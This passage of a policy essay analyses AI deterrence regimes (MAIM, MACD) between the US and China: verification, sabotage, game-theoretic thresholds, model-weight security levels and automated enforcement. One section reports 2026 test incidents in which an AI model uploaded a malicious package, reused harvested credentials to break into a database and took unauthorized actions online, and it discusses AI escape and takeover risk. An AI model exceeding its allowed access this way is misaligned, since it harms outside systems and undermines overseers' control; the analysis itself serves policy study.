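Stolen documents might not have settled the matter, though, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.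 If people with inside access couldn't be sure nearly four months later, a foreign government would have had a weak case for attacking on that basis.

The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A report on its newest model, dated the day before, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the research is heading.

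Anthropic had good reason to rely on expectations. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, and the company admitted that in the past it had recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. A rival is in a worse position. It will probably be late if it waits for observed results, but to act sooner it needs forecasts like those Anthropic withheld, and it would be attacking because of a prediction.

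The delay was long even in this unusually open case. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, and it published its assessment 13 months later. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within another year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November survey of forecasts, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If these forecasts are right, Hendrycks and Khoja were correct that the process would take months to years, but outsiders got their best evidence of it after half that time had passed.

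### What inspectors could verify

Governments might see more if they agreed to inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford, assesses which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. The researchers deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers.

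| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States might be able to verify a ban on recursion by the early 2030s, because it would be a rule about what data centers compute. It is less certain that they could catch a violation quickly enough to stop it, because that is closer to emergency detection.

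Harack and colleagues describe a way to inspect a data center without exposing its secrets. The data center would produce short codes, called cryptographic commitments, for the data and software it used. The codes wouldn't reveal the data or software, but they would prevent the owner from substituting different records later. The two countries would also build a neutral data center together. The owner would send its records there, and a program would check whether they matched the codes and whether the work had followed the rules, then release only the result.

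Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Governments could also attach new monitoring hardware to the network equipment. Developing and installing it might take as little as several months, although Harack and colleagues say using it on a large scale needs more research. New features inside the chips themselves would take several years. Harack and colleagues don't think spying can replace cooperation, because it is unlikely to provide reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centers are computing. Five years of work starting now would end in late 2031, well after the dates in the shortest forecasts.

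Finding data centers is easier than learning what they are used for. If inspectors found 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, as Plan A predicts, the rest would be too few for a fast secret project. By Davidson's rule that ten times the compute makes a project five times as fast, a project with 1.5 percent of a rival's compute would take about 19 times as long. Much better algorithms could shorten that time. Without them, the greater danger is that a state uses its declared data centers for forbidden work, which counting chips can't reveal.

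Inspectors would also have to be quick. On Davidson's figures, an intelligence explosion in 2033 would take only two weeks, so a delay of days could be fatal. If a cheating state started right after an inspection, monthly visits might miss the entire explosion and weekly visits might miss half of it. Daley writes that discovering a forbidden training run after its owner has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He proposes that data centers report continuously during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious results and penalties that increase with the offense.

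The need for secrecy makes it harder to agree on fast inspections. Harack and colleagues expect governments to bargain over how far inspections should lag behind the work, since a longer delay would ease their security concerns. Daley also worries about how much a rival could learn from routine monitoring. Records of chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centers do military work, and AI would make such inferences easier. A state that fears them will provide less data. Its rival will then be less certain, and its rival's politicians will demand more intrusive inspections.

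A similar problem arose in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

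### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would avoid much of this by moving the red line to an earlier stage that rivals can monitor more easily. Rivals could threaten to act when a state makes advanced chips, or when it gathers enough of them in data centers to develop frontier AI. Both require large industrial sites, so a rival could watch for them without the right to inspect anyone's software. The rival would also have more time to respond, because a state that broke the rule would still have to make or install the chips and then train its models.

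The limit would have to become stricter over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, 100 units of compute would do as much after two years as 900 units could at the start. To hold AI at its original level, governments would have to cut a limit of 100 units to about 11 over those two years. They would also be restricting an existing industry, and few of its investors would welcome a rule against using chips they have paid for.

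Abecassis acknowledges that an early line would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, which could weaken deterrence by making restraint less attractive. In the first section's example, restraint was worth 50 to a state, and a rival needed at least a 62.5 percent chance of stopping the race to deter it. Suppose an early line raises the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent, which raises the overall chance of stopping the race from 65 to 71 percent. If the lost benefits reduce the value of restraint to 45, the threshold rises to 69 percent and the threat still deters the state. If they reduce it to 40, the threshold rises to 75 percent and the state does better to race, despite the better detection. The example leaves out the extra time an early line would give the rival to attack more than once. Abecassis sees promise in combining threats with assurances that states will share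 the benefits of AI, which would make restraint worth more.

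## Whether the threat would be carried out and obeyed

A rival that spots a forbidden project in time must still decide whether to attack it, and the state that built it must then decide whether to stop. The first section's example assumed an 80 percent chance that the rival would attack and left out the decision to stop. Barnett and Scher leave open whether world leaders would order aggressive sabotage, and they worry that slow governments might not develop the means in time. Formal models often leave out the target's response. In the signaling games of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state that fears its rival's coming advantage chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. The game ends if it does, though a real target could still rebuild, retaliate or give in.

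### What a deterred state loses

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that a state would carry out the threat or that its target would obey it. They argued that the target loses about as much by halting its program as by being attacked, so it may as well race.

This holds if the state halts alone and the attack destroys only the project. It is weaker if the rival halts too. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would then give up its own project but also be rid of its competitor's. In the first section's example, a state that valued restraint at 50 and a disabled project at 45 would race unless the chance of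 sabotage was above 91 percent. If a mutual halt raised the value of restraint to 70, the threshold would fall to 55 percent. The RAND argument is strongest against the version of MAIM that relies on a threat alone, without a treaty.

Mazarr has since argued more bluntly that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could expect intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. The number of targets matters less if frontier training stays concentrated in a few places, or if the attacker can damage a project without destroying it. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. American generals might then hesitate to trust the model with weapons. Such a bluff would be easy to make and hard to disprove, but it would not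 stop the United States from using the model for more AI research.

The greatest concern in the RAND paper is instability. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block any later attack, so the rival can't safely wait for certainty. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

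Nuclear strategists worried about hair triggers because a country that fired first could save its own missiles. An attack on an AI project leaves the victim able to hit back, so a government that expects an attack gains little by striking first. It would hurry because it fears the other side will finish its project. If recursion takes a year, governments have months for warnings and talks, but if it takes a few weeks, the RAND description seems accurate.

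### Deterring the attacker

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat as evidence that a vague red line can deter. But if such threats work, they also deter China from launching a cyberattack on an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially when they can't be sure the sabotage would succeed.

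One reader of their article, largely sympathetic to MAIM, accepted this possibility and called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening". The term is apt because a state could leave every data center undefended and still not be exposed in any useful sense if nobody dared to attack them. To make a believable promise of restraint, the state would also have to limit its threats of retaliation, at least against sabotage that responds to a bid for dominance. A government could break this second commitment in a single speech, but supporters of exposure have written much less about it than about buildings.

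Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy as a real option for the United States, which would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Domestic politics might favor it, since opponents could portray any settlement under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail.

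Past practice also makes attacks on data centers less likely. Governments treat AI training as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would need to reverse this. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when these made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that no one would go far enough to stop it. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor for the opposite view, but Taylor was writing about great powers before 1918, when none had nuclear weapons.

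In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives another reason to expect restraint. If AI can't disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, that power can lose the race and still deter an invasion, so it has less to gain from a preventive attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar outcome, a "safe loss", in which a country loses the race but remains safe. Delaney adds that even a country with overwhelming military superiority might find that subduing China wasn't worth it. But Chinese leaders would have to believe all this while watching a rival pull ahead, and a government can start a preventive war out of mistaken fear.

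A threat deters only if the target also believes it. Mowshowitz argues that MAIM requires common knowledge, with each government confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival will escalate to stop it, and that the escalation will either succeed or lead to total war. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, as Delaney notes, so the United States might mistake a serious one for a bluff. China could make its threat more believable by starting with minor sabotage and working upward, but this would show the Americans which defenses to fix.

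An existing war would remove some of these inhibitions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's data centers. But exposure is supposed to support a promise made in peacetime, and a threat that becomes believable only in wartime does little to help with that.

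### Whether MAIM has a stable equilibrium

Some critics say that MAIM has no equilibrium comparable to that of nuclear deterrence. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In nuclear deterrence, nobody attacks because an attacker expects ruin in return. Under MAIM, they argue, sabotage is uncertain and may only cause a delay, while the first state to build superintelligence might win a practically unlimited prize, so racing would always look better than restraint.

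But an unlimited prize would justify any gamble with the slightest chance of success, even if nuclear retaliation were almost certain, and governments don't behave that way. If the prize is limited, the answer depends on how well sabotage works.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses four payoffs to illustrate the usual case for racing, which it then rejects. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Only the order of these numbers matters in the paper. Suppose we add to this example that a state holding back can sabotage one that races alone. If the sabotage works, the state that held back gets 3 instead of 0, and the racer gets 2 instead of 4.

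| Chance that sabotage works | Best choice if the other state holds back | Best choice if the other state races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Race (3.2 against 3) | Race (2 against 1.2) | Both race |
| 60% | Hold back (3 against 2.8) | Race (2 against 1.8) | Both hold back, or both race |
| 80% | Hold back (3 against 2.4) | Hold back (2.4 against 2) | Both hold back |

So every row has an equilibrium, and the dispute is about which one the rivals would reach. At 60 percent, each state wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports Katzke and Futerman's argument that the AI race already has this form, because racing raises everyone's risk of war and of losing control of AI. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad, as in RAND's one-shot game, where both countries sabotage each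 other.

The table assumes that sabotage has no downside for the saboteur. If sabotage might start a war, the state that held back from racing may decide against it. If it does, the effective chance of sabotage is zero, and both states race. Critics would do better to question whether the state would be willing to carry out sabotage than to claim that no equilibrium exists.

### Delaney's estimate

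Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The premises are that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, that China would therefore act to prevent it, and that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. He gives the first premise a chance of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each. The product (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) is about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months.

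The first figure reflects doubts about what Chinese leaders will believe. Delaney thinks China has good intelligence services, but he also thinks more influential people there than in the United States doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore follow American progress accurately and still misjudge where it was going. The second figure reflects the difficulty of ordering an attack. Delaney's list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centers, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions, including some high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. China is most likely to take the mildest actions, which are the least likely to cause a six-month delay.

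Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent, but their probabilities can be multiplied without that assumption because each later premise is conditional on the earlier ones. The last estimate, 60 percent, must then apply to the United States in cases where China has attacked, which may not be typical. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American escalation.

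Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the American government would back down, and Chinese leaders can partly tell whether it would. They attack 80 percent of the time if it would back down and 30 percent of the time if it would fight on. They still attack 60 percent of the time overall, but more of the attacks are against a government that would back down, so the combined estimate rises from 25 to 34 percent. China could also be less likely to attack a government that would back down, because that government might offer talks early and make an attack unnecessary. If China attacked such a government 50 percent of the time and a stubborn one 75 percent of the time, the overall rate would again be 60 percent, but the estimate would fall to 21 percent.

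Delaney's definition of success has a larger effect. He counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months. If the threat convinced the United States not to race, there would be no attack, and the calculation would count MAIM's best outcome as a failure. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, but his definition makes the 25 percent closer to the chance that sabotage works than to the chance that deterrence works, which could be higher.

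Even on that reading, the estimate is one researcher's judgment, and Delaney treats how long a standoff would last as a separate question. The estimate would be a weak basis for leaving valuable infrastructure undefended, but a 25 percent chance of effective sabotage is still far too high for a government in an AI race to ignore.

### Destroying your own compute to stop a rival

MACD requires more of the injured country than MAIM does. If one country breaks the deal, the other must destroy the offender's new compute, expecting to lose its own. Davidson, writing for Forethought, considers this the most worrying weakness of Plan A. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. Under MACD, the same fear would discourage the injured country from enforcing the deal, which is "the opposite result" from the one the plan needs.

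If the United States cheats, China can either destroy the data centers on both sides or leave them running and join the race. Destruction would bring certain and immediate economic losses, made larger by the need to destroy chip factories and robots too, and it would leave China further behind in compute. Davidson expects enormous pressure against an order to destroy them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its products, when only some of its sales were at stake.

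An illustrative calculation shows when the injured government would act. Let destruction leave it with 30 units of whatever it values. Standing by leaves it with 60, unless a disaster follows, such as subjugation by its rival or a loss of control over AI, which leaves it with nothing. If p is the chance of disaster, standing by is worth 60(1 − p), so the government should destroy the compute only if p is greater than one half. More generally, if D is the value of destruction, S the value of standing by safely and X what remains after a disaster, it should act when

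p > (S − D)/(S − X).

The table shows how far the threshold moves when one of these values changes.

| Case | Destruction leaves | Standing by leaves | Disaster leaves | Chance of disaster needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| The economy depends more heavily on compute | 10 | 60 | 0 | 83% |
| A nuclear deterrent survives the disaster | 30 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
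| The government can shut chips down without destroying them | 50 | 60 | 0 | 17% |

The second row shows that the growth that makes Plan A attractive also makes its threat harder to carry out. The third row applies Fearon's argument, which fits better if the disaster is the rival winning than if it is AI escaping everyone's control. The last row is a reason to prefer Plan A's chip locks to soldiers in Mongolia. China would risk much less by acting on a suspicion if it could stop American chips by withholding the coded messages and restart them after a settlement. A careful cheater would try to disable the locks beforehand, but the attempt might expose the cheating.

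Doubt about whether the rival has cheated also lowers the government's estimate of the risk. If the government is 80 percent sure that its rival has cheated, and thinks cheating would lead to disaster 60 percent of the time, it puts the overall chance of disaster at 48 percent. In the starting case, it would not attack, even though it believes that its rival is probably cheating and that cheating probably ends in disaster.

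### Changes of government and shared fear

Governments may disagree about the chance of disaster even when they have the same evidence. A president who puts it at 70 percent would enforce the deal in the starting case, but a successor who puts it at 40 percent would not. Plan A's deal would run from 2029 to 2040, with American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If each election had an 80 percent chance of producing a government willing to destroy the compute, the chance that both did would be 64 percent, leaving a 36 percent chance of at least one unwilling government. A country that wanted to cheat could wait for that government, so the least determined government matters more than the average one.

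Davidson therefore thinks MACD depends on both countries remaining strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. The kind of disaster a government fears matters as well as its likelihood. A government that mainly fears its rival's victory can respond by racing, since it might win. But if it fears that any hurried project could escape human control, starting its own would add to the danger, so destroying the compute looks better.

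Fear alone may not restrain anyone who lacks the means to act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where I is the initial investment, D is the damage from nuclear war (not the value of destroying compute, as above), and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 10, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth more than 120. If the damage doubles, it must be worth more than 220. So a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent.

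In the AI race, by contrast, an escaped superintelligence would ruin the state that waited along with the state that built it. Because waiting offers no protection, a worse disaster wouldn't make racing less attractive. Sabotage would give a state that feared this outcome a third choice, one that might prevent the disaster. This is one of the better arguments for leaving data centers exposed, because if they were well protected, even a government that expected the worst could only race or wait. But the option of sabotage helps only while that government remains frightened, and years of safe and profitable AI under a treaty might well reassure it.

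### Leaving the decision to a machine

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A cheater could then no longer count on leaders to hesitate or spend a week deciding. If the system worked, it would remove the delay, which Davidson fears most because an intelligence explosion in the late 2030s might last only days.

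False alarms would then become far more dangerous. Suppose each country's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly detecting a violation. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the two systems would destroy data centers by mistake is about 52 percent. If the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, the ten-year chance is still about 7 percent. Testing couldn't confirm that such errors were rare enough, because a test can't reproduce ten years of attempts by a hostile government to fool the system. That government might try to make the system miss a real violation or, if it depended less on compute than its rival did, to provoke an attack over an imaginary one.

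The system would also need control over weapons, so a plan meant to keep AI under human control would give one AI the power to destroy much of the world economy. Simpler software would reduce that danger, but it might be easier to deceive.

Automation also brings back the commitment problem. If a government can switch the system off, a later government that dislikes the treaty will do so, and its rival knows this. If it can't, it has given up the power to call off an attack it knows to be a mistake. Governments might accept an automatic system that only stopped sending coded messages to the chips, because they could reverse an error within hours. Physical destruction, the backup if the locks are broken, would still need a human order.

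### What players have done in games

No government has yet faced this choice, so the closest evidence comes from exercises. RAND held six runs of Two Moonshots, its crisis exercise about a $200 billion Chinese AGI program. In a second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants had to recommend what the American president should do.

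Many participants wanted to speed up American AI. They often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulations, and looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, some of which could have made relations with China less stable. These responses would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who emphasized safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

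This supports Davidson on two points. People playing advisers often favored speeding up the race, and their willingness to hold back depended on how much they feared the technology itself. But they were responding to a Chinese plan that might have failed, not to a clear breach of a treaty that both countries had signed. They also had to judge whether the technical claims were true before agreeing on anything else. Girven writes that RAND's exercises record "moments of hesitation" as well as decisions, and under MACD a few days of hesitation could let the cheater win.

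Players have been readier to use force in another game, Intelligence Rising, where teams represent governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Sabotage was also frequent in the games that MIRI described, but the projects continued anyway. Players seem more willing to attack than critics of MAIM expect, but they also seem less willing to stop their own projects than its supporters hope. Both choices are probably easier in a game, where players risk nothing real.

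A game called Tantalus is better designed for studying the decision to stop. According to War on the Rocks, players choose an action, then receive threats from the others, and can change their minds before the action takes effect. This lets researchers see when a threat has made someone abandon a planned attack, which is normally invisible. Researchers could use the same format to test whether a player who had planned a secret intelligence recursion would drop it after a threat of sabotage.

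In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the American government run an exercise on the decision to attack, to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS, 2026). China can hardly know what would provoke an American attack if the American government still has to work that out. A second team playing the Chinese government would also be useful, since the threat is worth making only if China would stop in response.

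## Whether exposure can be limited to one rival and kept up

A government that leaves its AI data centers open to attack intends to let one rival stop a bid for dominance. Thieves, terrorists and other states may exploit the same weakness, and an AI system that its operators no longer control may use it to escape. The weakness may also disappear before the rival needs it, because companies keep improving their security and can move their work elsewhere.

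### Who gets in at each level of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for frontier models, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | 2 |
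| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and RAND thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

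Delaney lists policies that would suit people who prefer MAIM to an American race, including not pursuing level 5 security. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and hack them more effectively, so they would have less need for missiles. This seems compatible with MAIM's own demand for strong information security, because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes defenses against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly level 3.

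Level 4 would be a doubtful compromise. A superpower could still break in with a top-priority operation, but RAND expects even the most capable states to carry out only a handful of those. A rival could therefore still attack, but Level 4 would stop most of the routine spying it needs to decide whether an attack is justified.

RAND's security levels rank attackers by strength, so a state can choose a level that keeps out criminals and lets in superpowers, but not one that lets in China while keeping out Russia.

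### What weak security costs

RAND counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judged that eight were probably feasible for states but not for criminals, terrorists or insiders. Exposing a project only to states depends on that gap, which AI may be narrowing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined tools designed for testing an organization's defenses with cheap open models. These tools search exhaustively and can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission.

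The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. This is mildly good news for MAIM, because it suggests a company can still keep out ordinary criminals without keeping out a superpower. The trend is less encouraging. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models with capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. These models can run on a user's own computers, so no company can cut off a criminal who has one.

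Attackers who can make many attempts at little expense are also more likely to get past a defense that works most of the time. Suppose a criminal gang's attempts to break in succeed once in 1,000 tries. If the gang makes 100 attempts a year, it has about a 10 percent chance of getting in. If AI agents let it make 1,000, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Repeated attempts on the same weakness are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, and recommends a national effort to reach the security level that Delaney suggests MAIM's supporters should avoid.

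Security also has to keep AI systems from getting out. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during tests in 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

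Anthropic (2026) found four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

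Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done, so these were not attempts to escape. But Anthropic did not discover one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August, and a careful foreign spy might go unnoticed for longer.

Isolation can't help when people deliberately connect a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers gave it internet access.

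*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and says the defenses against it overlap substantially with those against foreign governments. A state that forgoes level 5 to reassure China therefore also gives up some protection against its own AI. This is a serious drawback for MAIM, whose supporters also fear losing control of AI.

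### Guarding the model but not the building

A state could try to avoid these drawbacks by protecting the model and the research behind it while leaving the building, its power supply and its chips open to attack. These two kinds of protection can be partly separated. RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, and Thiergart and colleagues would apply different construction rules depending on whether a company wants to prevent theft alone or sabotage as well. A model can be well guarded against theft and still run on vulnerable equipment. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline.

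Protecting model weights would do the most to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, because a stolen model is ready to use. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who stole only the training methods would still need the chips and data to train a model.

Those methods are also harder to protect. A later RAND report points out that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, whereas a company can keep its weights in one place. A state that tried to guard both would probably still lose some research secrets to a determined rival.

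The larger difficulty is that good protection against theft also prevents mild sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues would train models on a network with no outside connections and allow only approved code to run near the weights. A hacker who can't reach the weights can't easily corrupt them either. The rival would have to attack power plants or fire missiles instead, which it would be less willing to do.

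In the first section's example, a rival had about a 65 percent chance of stopping a race. Suppose better security lowers the rival's chance of detecting the race from 90 to 70 percent, and having only physical attacks available lowers the chance that it acts from 80 to 40 percent. Its overall chance of stopping the race falls to 25 percent, far below the 62.5 percent needed for deterrence, even though the building is as fragile as before.

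A company might instead isolate the model but leave the computers that run its cooling system open to hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues list attacks on cooling as an option for overt sabotage. A rival could shut down the site this way without stealing anything or killing anyone. But a criminal gang could use the same weakness to demand a ransom, and current AI tools are good at finding neglected systems.

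The chip locks proposed for MACD would limit exposure better than weak security does, because using them requires the right key, while anyone with enough skill can exploit a security flaw. Beijing could stop American chips without giving criminals a way in. However, a third state could also shut the chips down by blocking the coded messages for long enough.

### States with little AI of their own

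Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia would also have less to fear from retaliation in kind, since it has few frontier data centers to lose. A settlement between the United States and China might not reassure Russia, which would fall behind both countries even if they agreed to develop AI slowly together.

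Covert sabotage would be especially attractive to such a state. A Russian operation that left Chinese traces could delay the American project and turn the United States and China against each other. The United States could promise to tolerate justified Chinese sabotage and punish everyone else's, but only if it could reliably identify who was responsible.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers show that a state may also attack for reasons unrelated to an AI race. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives three plausible motives: harming the Gulf states and American companies, learning about or disrupting military uses of the sites, and making ordinary people feel the war. The analysts think Iran was very unlikely to know whether the American or Israeli military used these particular data centers. A believable American promise not to seek AI dominance would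 not have protected the data centers.

Iran needed only drones, not a superpower's arsenal. Physical defenses, like level 3 security, can keep out some attackers but not others. Guards and anti-drone jammers could stop a small attack, though large swarms of cheap drones might still get through. The site would remain open to hypersonic missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues say no above-ground data center can currently withstand. An agreement about data centers would then need a rule against upgrading these defenses, like the 1972 treaty's rule on anti-aircraft missiles.

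Distance also offers some protection, since few states could hit an American data center with missiles launched from home. But any state can try to hack one or hire saboteurs. A government that wants only superpowers to be able to attack its sites would therefore do better to leave them open to missiles than to hackers, though missiles are what a rival would be least willing to use.

### How quickly exposure could end

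Large radars like the one at Krasnoyarsk would have given the parties to the 1972 treaty years of warning of a national missile defense. Some of the ways a state could protect an AI project would give far less warning. The times in the table for dispersed training and orbital data centers are rough judgments.

| Way of ending exposure | Time needed | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| National missile defense | Many years | Large radars under construction |
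| Better cybersecurity | Days for one repair; perhaps six months for level 5, after years of preparation | Very little |
| Dispersed training | Perhaps months, if the sites already exist | Little, because the sites look the same |
| Buried data centers | Three to five times as long as an ordinary site | Excavation, though not always its purpose |
| Data centers in orbit | Years | The launches and the satellites |

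#### Cybersecurity

Routine software repairs can unintentionally end exposure to hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. If Apple discovers the iPhone flaw, it will fix it for everyone, even if the American government has promised China that AI companies will stay exposed.

AI has sped up these repairs. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, received more than 1,000 security fixes in a single month in 2026. Suppose a rival knows ten secret flaws that would let it into an AI project, and each has a 20 percent chance of being repaired in any month. The chance that at least one still works is 95 percent after six months but only 51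 percent after a year. The rival would have to keep finding new flaws, and it couldn't test the old ones without risking discovery.

For now, the rival may find security flaws faster than companies repair them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because companies can't yet rely on automated defenses. Exposure to hackers might therefore grow for a while and then shrink quickly, without any government intending either change.

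The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though this doesn't commit their companies to anything. The plan is to do the slow work, such as designing secure chips and building suitable facilities, early enough that a company can activate level 5 within six months of deciding to.

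A country that gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still had to build its missile defense, but an AI company could have most of its defenses built before it decided to stop leaving its data centers exposed. A rival that saw these preparations would learn only that the company wanted the option. The rival could object to all such preparations, including those of companies that only feared thieves, or wait for a final step that it might not see.

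#### Dispersed training

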